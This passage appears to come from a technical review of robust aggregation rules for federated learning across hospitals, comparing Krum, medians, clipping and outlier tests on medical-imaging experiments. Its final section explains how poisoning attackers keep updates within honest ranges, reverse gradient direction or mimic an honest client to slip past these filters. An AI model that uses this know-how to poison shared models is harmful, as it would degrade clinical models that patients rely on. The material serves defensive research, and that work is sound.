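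The server then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the others for that round. In the example, each score covers three neighbours, and the scores, in order, are 0.29, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.50 and 24.17. The second score is the lowest, so the server uses the second update, which is 0.9.

The score leaves out distant updates because including them would let attackers cooperate. The update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others is the one nearest the mean. Suppose four honest hospitals send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 while two attackers send 96.3 and 20. The first attacker's update is too far from the others to be chosen, but it moves the mean to 20, so a rule that counted every distance would choose the second attacker's update. Blanchard and colleagues also considered looking for the most compact group of $n - f$ updates, but rejected this because the number of groups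 grows exponentially. For six hospitals and $f = 1$ there are only six groups to check, so that objection does not apply to a small consortium.

Krum requires $n \ge 2f + 3$ hospitals to tolerate $f$ bad ones, so it needs five to tolerate one. With four hospitals, each update's score would depend only on its distance to its nearest neighbour. An attacker could then send a near copy of one hospital's update, which would give both updates scores close to zero, and so choose which hospital's update the server used.

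A later version of Krum counts one more neighbour and needs only $n > 2f$. In the example it selects 1.0, where the original selects 0.9. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a robustness guarantee for this later version. Two other papers describe Krum in ways that do not match the original. *An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the later version's neighbour count. *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues, 2022) says that Krum scores clients by their distance from the mean update. Taken literally, that method would select 1.4, and two attackers can defeat it. A consortium should therefore check which formula its software uses, especially with four hospitals, where the original is unusable.

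Using one update per round wastes what the other hospitals have learned, so Multi-Krum averages $m$ updates instead. Blanchard and colleagues first proposed running Krum, removing the winner and running it again, but their condition $n - m > 2f + 2$ would allow just one selection from six hospitals with $f = 1$. The usual version computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = n - f = 5$, it drops the update of 4.0 and averages the rest to get 1.02. Setting $m = n - f$ means the server always drops $f$ clients, even when all of them are honest.

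Krum's original guarantee assumes that all honest updates are independent and precise estimates of the same gradient. For $n = 6$ and $f = 1$, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about 24% of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a good model, so this condition eventually fails, and Blanchard and colleagues say that attackers may then exploit the noise. Client drift and differences between patients make the condition even harder for hospitals to meet.

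Newer guarantees measure a rule's error against the honest clients' differences, without assuming a common distribution. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the robustness coefficient of a rule $F$ as

$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup \frac{\lVert F(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2}$$

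Here $S$ is the set of $n - f$ honest clients, $\bar\Delta_S$ is the mean of their updates, and the supremum is the worst case over all updates and choices of $S$. A low coefficient keeps the result close to the honest mean. But the coefficient multiplies the variance of the honest updates, so the same rule gives a weaker guarantee when hospitals differ more.

For six hospitals and $f = 1$, no rule can have a coefficient below 0.25. The bounds put Krum's coefficient between 0.67 and 7.29 and Multi-Krum's between 1 and 3.73. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is safer, although Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which it outperformed Krum. They present their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for the same version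 of the rule.

The lower bound for Multi-Krum comes from a simple case. Four honest hospitals send 0, a fifth honest hospital sends −1, and an attacker sends 0.99. The fifth hospital's update is slightly further from the group than the attacker's, so the server drops it and keeps the attacker's. The resulting average is about 0.2, whereas the honest mean is −0.2.

Another weakness of Krum, and of any rule that outputs one client's whole update, is that it must choose a corrupted update if a transmission fault corrupts a different parameter in each hospital's update. The median of each parameter can still be accurate, because most of the values for that parameter are correct. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that selects a single client's update can be resilient to such scattered corruption.

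Bulyan combines both approaches. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced it because, in a model with many parameters, an attacker can make a large change to one parameter while keeping the update's total distance from other updates normal. The server first uses Krum repeatedly to select $n - 2f$ clients. For each parameter, it then discards $2f$ of the selected clients' values and averages the remaining $n - 4f$. Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f + 3$, so at least three values are left to average. With seven hospitals, one of them bad, the server selects five, rejecting at least one honest hospital, and averages three values per parameter. Seven is the minimum for tolerating one bad hospital, so the heart, breast-cancer and skin-image consortia, which have four or six clients, are too small to use Bulyan.

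### Rules that limit influence

The geometric median keeps every client but limits how strongly each one can pull on the result. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) defines it as the point $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \lVert z - \Delta_i \rVert$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one. The mean minimises the same sum with each distance squared, which is why distant clients pull on it harder. Without the square, a client pulls equally hard from any distance. In one dimension this gives an ordinary median, so in the example any value from 1.0 to 1.1 is a solution. The result can withstand bad clients as long as they are a minority.

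There is usually no direct formula for the minimum, so the server approaches it in steps using Weiszfeld's algorithm. *FedSECA* (2024) writes the step as a weighted average:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \beta_i \Delta_i}{\sum_i \beta_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\max(\varepsilon, \lVert v - \Delta_i \rVert)}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The example starts from the mean of 1.52, and successive steps give 1.27, 1.18 and 1.11. The weight of the 4.0 update falls from 17% to 2.5% in the first step and to 1.2% in the third. *FedSECA* stops after three steps, and by then the example's result is close to the range of solutions.

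Centred clipping limits how far each update may lie from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's combined update. Malkani gives the step as

$$v \leftarrow v + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i (\Delta_i - v)\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

An update within $\tau$ of $v$ counts in full. The server moves any other update straight towards $v$ until it is $\tau$ away. In the example, if $v = 1.0$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the update of 4.0 counts as 1.5, and a single step gives 1.10. Whatever a client sends, it can move the result by at most $\tau/n$ per step, which is 0.083 here.

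This rule requires the server to choose the radius $\tau$, but not to estimate $f$. A very large radius gives the ordinary mean, while a very small one keeps the result close to the old reference. Malkani started from the median distance between honest updates and the previous result, then checked alternatives on validation data. Malkani chose a radius of 0.03 for the heart and breast-cancer data and 1 for the skin images, so a value that suits one model may be useless for another. A real server would also have to estimate how far honest updates typically are from the previous result without knowing which clients were honest.

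### Explicit outlier tests

Krum and the trimmed mean discard a fixed number of updates or values, whether or not any look unusual, whereas an explicit outlier test can discard none or several. One such test is the Grubbs test from classical statistics, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean. Yao and colleagues use it in a filter called FedGaf.

In one version, the server computes the Euclidean distance between every pair of models and gives each client a score $E_i$, the sum of its $n - f - 1$ largest distances to other clients. It then computes

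$$G_i = \frac{E_i - \bar{E}}{\sigma_E}$$

where $\bar E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The server removes any client with $G_i$ above a cut-off $\gamma$, recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the remaining scores, and repeats until it finds nobody else to remove.

In a small consortium, the result is sensitive to the cut-off $\gamma$. In the example, the scores are 4.7, 4.0, 3.8, 3.8, 4.2 and 12.3, which gives the last hospital $G = 2.22$. With a cut-off of 2, the server removes that hospital and stops. With a cut-off of 1.5, it also removes the hospitals with updates of 0.7 ($G = 1.79$) and then 1.4 ($G = 1.51$), which makes half of the hospitals. With a cut-off of 3, it could never remove anyone, because an extreme score also raises the standard deviation, and with six clients this keeps $G$ from exceeding $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. If two hospitals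 tie for the highest score, $G$ cannot exceed 1.41 for either of them.

FedGaf's other tests use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In the example, all six updates have the same sign, so their cosine similarities are all 1 and the 4.0 does not stand out, though an update of −1.0 would. While the model is still inaccurate, FedGaf removes clients whose direction differs too much from the others'. Later, it runs the distance test in parallel with a reversed cosine test, which removes clients whose models are too similar to one another. Yao and colleagues added the reversed test after finding that, as accuracy rose in an experiment with swapped labels, honest models became less alike and malicious ones more alike. Each test produces a candidate model, and the server chooses between them after the clients evaluate both on their own data.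 In a medical consortium, the reversed test might single out honest hospitals that share equipment, such as the two London hospitals with Philips scanners.

Isik-Polat, Polat and Kocyigit (2021), in *ARFED*, apply a test based on quartiles to each layer of a neural network. For every client, the server measures the distance between the layer's parameters at the start and end of local training. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the quartiles of those distances, any distance outside the range

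$$\left[\,Q_1 - 1.5(Q_3 - Q_1),\; Q_3 + 1.5(Q_3 - Q_1)\,\right]$$

is an outlier. The server drops the whole client if any of its layers is an outlier. In the example, with quartiles found by interpolation, the limits are 0.33 and 1.93, so only 4.0 is outside them. The method needs no estimate of $f$. But a model with many layers gives an honest hospital many chances to fail: if it had a 1% chance of exceeding the limits in each of 20 layers, independently, the server would drop it in 18% of rounds. A distance also says nothing about direction, so a hospital that reversed the sign of its update would pass exactly when its honest update would have passed.

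Alkhunaizi and colleagues propose Distance-based Outlier Suppression (DOS), which turns outlier scores into weights. It has three steps:

1. The server computes the distance between every pair of clients' parameters in two ways and puts the results in two $n \times n$ tables. The Euclidean distance is $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$, and the cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity of $w_i$ and $w_j$.
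2. An outlier detector called COPOD (copula-based outlier detection) treats each client's row of distances as one observation. It estimates how improbably high or low each entry is compared with the others in its column and combines these estimates into a score. The server averages each client's scores from the two tables to get $r_i$.
3. The server converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the new model is the weighted average of the clients' parameters:

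$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{-r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j}}, \qquad w_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i w_i$$

Weight falls exponentially as the score rises, so a client whose score is 3 points higher than another's gets about a twentieth of the other's weight. A high score makes a client's weight negligible, but never exactly zero. The formula does not include a hospital's number of records, so Barcelona would lose the advantage that FedAvg gives it in the skin-image data.

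With two distances, the server can detect updates that are unusual in size or direction. Alkhunaizi and colleagues chose COPOD because, unlike the alternatives they tried, it does not need to be told in advance what proportion of clients are abnormal. They designed DOS for consortia in which fewer than half of the clients are bad. Because unequal scores always produce unequal weights, an honest hospital with unusual distances loses influence even when nobody is attacking.

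### One example, two correct answers

The table gives the results for the six updates and the smallest number of hospitals each rule needs to tolerate one or two bad ones. For the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping, these minimums follow from the requirement that a majority of clients be honest.

| Rule | What it discounts | Hospitals needed for $f = 1$ / $f = 2$ | Result |
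|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing | Tolerates none | 1.52 |
| Coordinate-wise median | All but the middle values of each parameter | 3 / 5 | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean | The $f$ highest and lowest values of each parameter | 3 / 5 | 1.10 |
| Krum, original | All clients but one | 5 / 7 | 0.90 |
| Krum, later version | All clients but one | 3 / 5 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum, five kept | The client with the highest score | 5 / 7 | 1.02 |
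| Bulyan | $2f$ clients, then $2f$ values of each parameter | 7 / 11 | Unavailable |
| Geometric median, three steps | The extra pull of distant clients | 3 / 5 | 1.11 |
| Centred clipping, $\tau = 0.5$ | Distance beyond the radius | 3 / 5 | 1.10 |
| Grubbs filter, $\gamma = 2$ | Clients above the cut-off | No fixed number | 1.02 |

If the 4.0 is poisoned, the server should recover the mean of the other five updates, which is 1.02. All the available filters come within 0.12 of that value, while the plain mean is off by 0.50. Discounting the sixth hospital's update is correct in this case, and the choice of filter hardly matters.

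Now suppose the 4.0 comes from an honest specialist hospital whose patients need a large change to this parameter. The intended result is then the mean of all six updates, 1.52. All the filters fall short of it, by between 0.41 and 0.62, which disadvantages the specialist hospital's patients. The original Krum falls short by the most. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a server with no other information, such as a reference dataset, will treat the attacker and the specialist hospital alike.

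## Do the filters help when a hospital's updates are faulty or poisoned?

Filters help most when a bad hospital sends an update that has little to do with any patient data, such as random noise. Tests on medical images show this, although the hospitals were simulated. The case for a filter is weaker when a hospital trains correctly on wrong labels, and plain averaging can do better than filtering if the honest hospitals' data differ enough.

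### Early tests on X-rays and skin images

In 2022, Alkhunaizi and colleagues tested DOS, their filter based on outlier scores, with ten simulated clients. They divided about 191,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection equally between the clients, so that each had similar data, and trained a neural network to recognise 13 conditions. Up to four clients sent faulty or poisoned updates. Some trained on swapped labels, some sent random noise instead of a model, and some multiplied their parameters by a constant before sending them. The table gives the AUC on a common test set, averaged over all 100 rounds.

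| Scenario | DOS | Median | Krum | Trimmed mean | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One client swaps labels | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two swap labels, two send noise | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Four send noise | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four send noise or scaled parameters | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the five scenarios | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

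FedAvg fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in all three scenarios with noise, while DOS never fell below 0.67. The averages include the scenario with no attack. Over the four attacks alone, DOS averaged 0.68, the median and Krum 0.65, and FedAvg 0.55.

With four of the ten clients sending noise, the trimmed mean scored 0.50 and the median 0.69. The trimmed mean could have matched the median, since the two are equal when four values are discarded at each end, so the researchers evidently trimmed fewer. A consortium that underestimates $f$ could also trim too few.

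One client with swapped labels did almost no damage, and FedAvg performed as well as the best filters. But an average over 13 conditions can hide much worse performance on one of them. Alkhunaizi and colleagues note that relabelling a small part of one class left FedAvg's overall accuracy unchanged, although accuracy on that class would suffer.

They also divided 10,015 skin images from the HAM10000 collection so that clients had different mixes of seven lesion types. DOS had an AUC of 0.70 with no attack, between 0.695 and 0.711 with one to five bad clients, and 0.554 with six. In a smaller federation, its AUC was 0.725 with two bad clients out of five. DOS therefore withstood up to five bad clients when the disease mix varied, but the researchers report no results for FedAvg or other filters on these images, so the test does not show that DOS did better than the alternatives.

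The attacks on the skin-image model were also crude. In one attack, two clients sent noise, a third multiplied its parameters by 100, and a fourth multiplied its parameters by −0.5. An honest hospital is unlikely to send anything similar, so DOS did not have to distinguish a bad client from an honest but atypical one. The test set was common to all clients, so the AUC might barely have changed if DOS had discounted an honest client with unusual patients. The researchers left fairness between clients for future work.

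### Corrupted images of kidney stones

A dirty lens or badly adjusted camera is a more ordinary problem than a hospital that sends noise. In *FedAgain*, Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026) simulated such faults with kidney stone images from three collections. They distributed the images among ten clients, distorted some clients' training images with blur, noise or contrast changes, and trained a classifier for ten rounds.

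Their filter, FedAgain, gives client $i$ the trust score

$$T_i = \frac{1}{E_i D_i + \varepsilon}$$

where $E_i$ is the current shared model's loss on the client's own validation images, $D_i$ is the distance its parameters move during local training, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The server divides each score by the total to get the client's weight. An honest hospital with unusual patients will tend to have both a high loss and a large movement, so the formula penalises it twice.

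FedAgain also relies on clients to report their own loss, which makes it better suited to accidental faults than to attacks. In the paper's example, a client with a loss of 0.25 and a movement of 0.8 gets a score of about 5. A poisoned client that falsely reported a loss of zero would get a score of 1,000. Against nine honest clients with scores of 5, it would receive 96% of the total weight.

With one corrupted client out of ten, all the methods had accuracies within about two percentage points of one another, and FedAvg scored 75.3%. The table gives the results for more corrupted clients, averaged over seven sets of images.

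| Rule | Three corrupted clients, strong distortion | Four corrupted clients, strongest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.6% | 68.1% |
| Median | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Bulyan | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| FedAgain | 72.7% | 72.9% |

FedAgain beat FedAvg, but the much simpler median beat both. The coordinate-wise median does not require the server to know how many clients are bad, although Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues argue that the median is less practical because it does. Bulyan unsurprisingly did poorly with four corrupted clients, since with ten clients its guarantee covers only one bad client.

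The researchers then kept three clients corrupted and varied how the data differed between clients. With a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.5$, the median scored 72.9%, FedAgain 71.8% and FedAvg 68.5%. When each client specialised in a few types of stone, the filters lost their advantage, with FedAvg scoring 75.3%, FedAgain 75.0% and the median 74.0%.

That reversal would matter for specialist hospitals, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports the same accuracies for FedAvg and the median, to two decimal places, as in the earlier test with one corrupted client and an even split. Two separate experiments are unlikely to produce identical figures, so it is unclear which test the figures come from. The standard deviations, between 7 and 15 points, are also much larger than the differences in accuracy.

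In another test, with five clients, FedAgain beat FedAvg by about five percentage points on two of the three collections (83.0% against 78.2%, and 82.1% against 77.0%) and matched it on the third. This test did not include the median.

### A filter with its own clean data

A server can judge updates more directly if it has trustworthy patient data of its own. Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues (2025), in *OptiGradTrust*, give the server 1,000 clean validation images. For each update, the server computes six measurements:

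- the error when a network trained on past honest updates tries to reproduce it
- its similarity in direction to an update computed on the server's clean data
- its average similarity in direction to the other clients' updates
- its length
- the share of its values that have the same sign as in the server's own update
- an estimate of how much it improves the model on the clean data

OptiGradTrust uses further neural networks to turn these measurements into a weight for each client. In the medical test, ten clients learned to sort brain scans by the severity of Alzheimer's disease, and three of them were malicious. The attackers amplified all or part of their updates, reversed them, added noise, or trained on data with half the labels changed. When the data was split unevenly between clients (Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$), OptiGradTrust averaged 95.0% accuracy over the five attacks. FLGuard,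 the best of the three other defences, averaged 93.4%. Label changes did the most damage, but OptiGradTrust still scored 94.4% against them.

These results are hard to apply to hospitals. The scans were synthetic images made by a generative network, so they may lack the differences between real scanners. The server also had more images than any client, each of which had about 700. A consortium that can assemble a clean dataset like the server's has already solved part of what makes filtering difficult.

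Karami and colleagues do not report how plain averaging, the median or Krum performed under these attacks. They did compare training methods without attackers on the same kind of split, and FedAvg scored 84.2% while their own method scored 95.2%. Their method keeps batch-normalisation layers local, as FedBN does, and adds FedProx's penalty. OptiGradTrust also uses this method, so much of its advantage over ordinary FedAvg may come from handling differing data better rather than from removing attackers.

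The researchers also tried excluding clients outright with a cut-off instead of giving them partial weights. On the brain scans, only 43% to 75% of the excluded clients were malicious, depending on the attack. The figure would be 43% if the server excluded all three attackers and four of the seven honest clients. The exclusion of honest clients is the researchers' main argument for partial weights.

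### Poisoning when the data differ more

*Towards Robust Federated Learning*, by Soubih, Lahmer and colleagues, varied both the poisoning and how much the clients' data differed, to find out whether differing data make poisoning worse. It used no filter, and compared FedAvg with FedNova, which corrects for unequal amounts of local training. The data were small images of blood cells in eight classes, divided among 50 clients. Malicious clients, 30% of the total, trained on data in which they had changed most of the labels.

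Soubih and colleagues found that poisoning did more harm when the clients' data differed more, and that FedNova was more resilient than FedAvg. The number of malicious clients mattered more than the share of records each one poisoned. These findings suggest that a consortium should worry more about a fault that affects several hospitals, such as an error in shared labelling software, than about a modest error rate at a single hospital.

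FedNova's advantage needs confirmation. The paper's formula weights each client's model in proportion to its number of local steps, but FedNova is meant to stop clients from gaining influence by taking more steps. If the software followed that formula, the researchers tested a method other than FedNova.

The set-up also resembles a network of phones more than a group of hospitals, because only five of the 50 clients took part in each round. If the server chose them at random, malicious clients would have been a majority in about 15% of rounds. In a consortium where every hospital takes part in every round, the proportion of malicious clients stays the same.

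### When the plain mean does better

A filter protects the model from bad updates but also discards information from honest hospitals. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares these two effects when the only fault is wrong labels. Any number of an affected client's labels may be wrong, but the client computes its updates correctly and sends them unaltered.

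Suppose five honest hospitals send updates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 for one parameter, so their mean is 1. A sixth hospital has wrong labels and sends $x$. The median of the six values is 0 whatever $x$ is, so it differs from the honest mean by 1. The plain mean of the six is $(5 + x)/6$, which differs from the honest mean by $|x - 1|/6$. The plain mean is more accurate than the median when $x$ is less than 6 from the honest mean. For example, if $x$ is −3, the plain mean is off by 0.67.

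The general result depends on two quantities. Let $F$ be the average loss over the honest hospitals, and let $\tilde F_i$ be the loss that hospital $i$ computes with its wrong labels. Peng and colleagues assume that, for every model $w$,

$$\lVert \nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F(w) \rVert \le \xi \quad \text{for honest hospitals},$$

$$\lVert \nabla \tilde F_i(w) - \nabla F(w) \rVert \le A \quad \text{for poisoned ones}.$$

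$\xi$ limits how far any honest hospital's gradient lies from the honest average, and $A$ does the same for the poisoned ones. In the example, $\xi = 4$. The proof also assumes that the honest loss is smooth and has a minimum value, and that the noise from training on random records is limited.

Let $\delta = f/n$ be the fraction of poisoned hospitals. The plain mean gives them a total weight of $\delta$, so they can move the average gradient by at most $\delta A$. A filter's error depends instead on the honest hospitals' differences. Peng and colleagues describe each filter by a number $\rho$ such that its result is never further than $\rho$ times the largest honest deviation from the honest mean. After long training, the squared length of the honest gradient, which would be zero at the best model, has a bound proportional to

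$$\delta^2 A^2 \ \text{ for the mean}, \qquad \rho^2 \xi^2 \ \text{ for a filter},$$

with the same constant in both cases. The mean therefore has the better bound when $\delta A < \rho \xi$.

When at most a third of the hospitals are poisoned, every filter has a $\rho$ of at least $\delta/(1 - 2\delta)$. The mean therefore has a better bound than even the best possible filter if $A < \xi/(1 - 2\delta)$. If one hospital in six is poisoned, this condition is $A < 1.5\xi$, which gives the limit of 6 in the example. If one in four is poisoned, it is $A < 2\xi$, so with a single poisoned hospital, the condition is easier to meet in smaller groups.

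The table gives the bounds, omitting constants, when $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size. The FABA filter repeatedly removes the update furthest from the mean.

| Rule | Bound on the remaining error |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2 \xi^2 / (1 - 2\delta)^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta \xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2 \xi^2 / (1 - 3\delta)^2$ |
| Plain mean | $\delta^2 \xi^2$ |
| Best possible without knowing who is poisoned | $\delta^2 \xi^2$ |

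When few clients are poisoned, the trimmed mean and FABA have bounds of the same order as the plain mean. The trimmed mean's bound grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches a half, and FABA's does so as $\delta$ approaches a third. These are upper bounds, so a filter may do better in practice.

### Why wrong labels have a limited effect

The argument depends on $A$ being limited. In the heart-disease model, the gradient for the intercept is the average predicted risk minus the proportion of patients who are sick, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the average predicted risk is 50%, a hospital where 40% of patients are sick sends a gradient of 0.1. If it reversed every label, it would send −0.1. Both are closer to zero than the −0.4 from the honest cardiac centre.

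Other parameters can change more, because reversed labels also reverse the relationship between measurements and disease. Peng and colleagues prove the same kind of limit on $A$ and $\xi$ for all the parameters of softmax regression, the version of this model for several classes. If each honest client has records from only one class, and no two share a class, $\xi$ is large enough to be of the same order as $A$. They have no proof for neural networks, but $A$ also stayed limited in their experiments.

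The result fails for arbitrary updates because the mean's error grows with $A$, and a client that can send any update can make $A$ as large as it likes. For example, the theorem does not cover an attacker who trains on poisoned labels but then multiplies the resulting update by 100.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits and small photographs, with ten clients, one of them poisoned. In the main tests, the poisoned client replaced each label $b$ with either $9 - b$ or the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. The mean was clearly the least accurate rule for softmax regression on digits when the data were evenly divided. It was the most accurate when each client had one class, although no rule matched the accuracy of training without poisoning. With two or three poisoned clients, the mean was still generally the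 most accurate rule on the one-class split.

Using a small neural network, the researchers varied the Dirichlet split and the share of labels the poisoned client changed. The table gives some of the accuracies on digits. LFighter, a filter designed for swapped labels, groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels changed | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
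|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2% | 89.4% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 85.7% | 81.1% | 89.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

The results are less favourable to the mean than the paper's title suggests. When the poisoned client changed every label, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by about 11 points at a parameter of 0.1 and by 8 at 0.05. The mean overtook FABA only at lower values, where the data were more uneven, and LFighter stayed ahead of the mean until the parameter reached 0.01.

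When the client changed 60% of its labels or fewer, the mean was either the best rule or within 0.4 points of it in all six splits tested. Few accidental faults would mislabel more than that, although swapping the codes for sick and healthy could.

The row with no changed labels shows the effect of filtering when nothing is wrong. On the most uneven split, the trimmed mean scored more than 14 points lower than plain averaging, and FABA and LFighter scored about 8 points lower. The honest clients in this split had trained on different digits, so when the server discounted some of them, it also discarded what they had learned.

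These experiments used no medical data. The clients sent an update after every training step, whereas hospitals using FedAvg take many local steps between updates, during which wrong labels can move a model much further. The clients also had equal weight, whereas FedAvg weights hospitals by how much data they have, so a larger hospital with wrong labels would do more harm.

### Which faults call for a filter

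A consortium needs a filter or some other limit on updates to protect against gross corruption, such as noise or parameters multiplied by a large constant. Plain averaging failed completely under such faults in the chest X-ray tests. These faults are also the easiest to detect, so a server can set a lenient limit that honest hospitals are unlikely to exceed.

Poor images are a less urgent reason to use a filter. In the kidney-stone tests, the choice of rule mattered little when one client out of ten was corrupted, but with three or four corrupted, the median was five to seven points more accurate than FedAvg. A filter is therefore more useful when several hospitals might have the same fault.

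For label errors, whether a filter is better than the plain mean depends on how much the hospitals' data differ. If the data are alike, a filter does little harm and can help considerably, as in Yin and colleagues' test with reversed digit labels. If the data differ strongly and only some labels are wrong, the plain mean is the better default. A hospital that has reversed all its labels is an exception, because some filters then gained much more than they lost. But $\xi$ and $A$ are hard to measure without knowing which hospitals have correct labels, so a consortium cannot simply calculate which case applies.

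The strongest reason to filter updates is deliberate manipulation, because a single malicious client can move a plain average anywhere. The tests with noise and rescaling are only weak evidence that filters protect against such manipulation, since an attacker who knows about the filter can send a less conspicuous update.

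## How can an attacker exploit the filter?

An outlier filter measures how far an update lies from the others, not how much harm it would do. An attacker can therefore damage the model by sending harmful updates that lie no farther from the others than an honest hospital's would. The more the honest hospitals differ, the farther the attacker's updates can lie from the others and still pass the filter.

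With a trimmed mean, an attacker has more room to distort the result when the honest values are more spread out. In the earlier example, five honest hospitals send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which have a mean of 1.02. If the sixth hospital is an attacker who wants a low result and also sends 0.7, the server discards one 0.7 and the 1.4 and gets 0.925. Sending −1,000 would do no more damage and would be much easier to notice. If each honest value were eleven times as far from 1.02, matching the lowest one would reduce the result by 1.045 instead of 0.095. The result would be −0.025, and the model would move slightly in the wrong direction.

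### Small changes to many parameters

Early work on filters assumed that an attacker had to change at least one parameter a lot. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters are enough. The malicious clients keep every value within the range that honest clients might send, and the many small errors add up. The attacker estimates that range from honest updates computed by the clients it controls, so it doesn't need to see anyone else's. The estimate is good only if those clients resemble the others.

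Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small photographs in ten classes, with 51 clients, about a fifth of them malicious. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack reduced that accuracy by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a variant of the trimmed mean, and 28% with plain averaging. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the malicious updates with all the honest ones, whereas Krum could select a malicious update and use it undiluted. Even with 5% of clients malicious, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

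These clients had similar data, so the attack works without differences between hospitals. How much damage it does varies with the task. When the researchers applied the same relative shift to every client's parameters, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on handwritten digits and from 59.6% to 20.9% on the photographs. They explain that clients disagree more on a harder task, which leaves more room for a harmful change.

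Checking each round separately may not reveal an attack. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) points out that a small bias that is hard to detect in any one round accumulates if the attacker repeats it.

### Updates that point the wrong way

Many filters are proven to keep their result within some distance of the honest mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argue in *Fall of Empires* that this is not enough, because training depends on the direction of the result. If $g$ is the true gradient and $F$ is the filter's output, the loss should fall only if their inner product $\langle g, F \rangle$ is positive, meaning they point in broadly the same direction. As the model improves, $g$ shrinks towards zero, but the differences between clients remain. An error that was harmless early in training can then be large enough to reverse the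 direction of $F$.

In their example for the median, three honest clients send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, which makes the median −0.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. If only the attacker sending −4 took part, the median would be 0 and the parameter would stop changing.

An attack on Krum must be subtler because Krum ignores distant updates. In another example, six honest gradients range from 0 to 0.5 and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the attackers' values are identical and close to the lowest honest values.

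Xie and colleagues confirmed both weaknesses in tests on photographs with 25 clients. They assumed a very powerful attacker, who controlled 11 or 12 of the clients and could see every honest gradient. They also suggest that the median did well in Yin and colleagues' test with reversed digit labels because the bad gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest ones. An effective attack puts them all on one side.

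### Copying an honest hospital

Attackers can also do harm by copying an honest client's update. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in their bucketing paper, all the malicious clients copy the same honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence. Suppose two honest hospitals send −1 and two send +1, so the honest mean is 0. If an attacker copies one of the +1 updates, the mean rises to 0.2 but the median becomes +1.

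The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious.

| Rule | Clients have similar data | Clients have different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

The attack did little harm under any rule when clients had similar data, because a copy of one client then differs little from the others. When the data differed, the plain mean beat every filter, but it still gave the copied client 24% of the total weight, compared with 5% among the 20 honest clients alone.

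Mimicry was also effective in more recent tests. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), a version that copies an honest outlier was often the most damaging of five attacks, both against filters used alone and against filters combined with bucketing, which first averages small random groups of updates.

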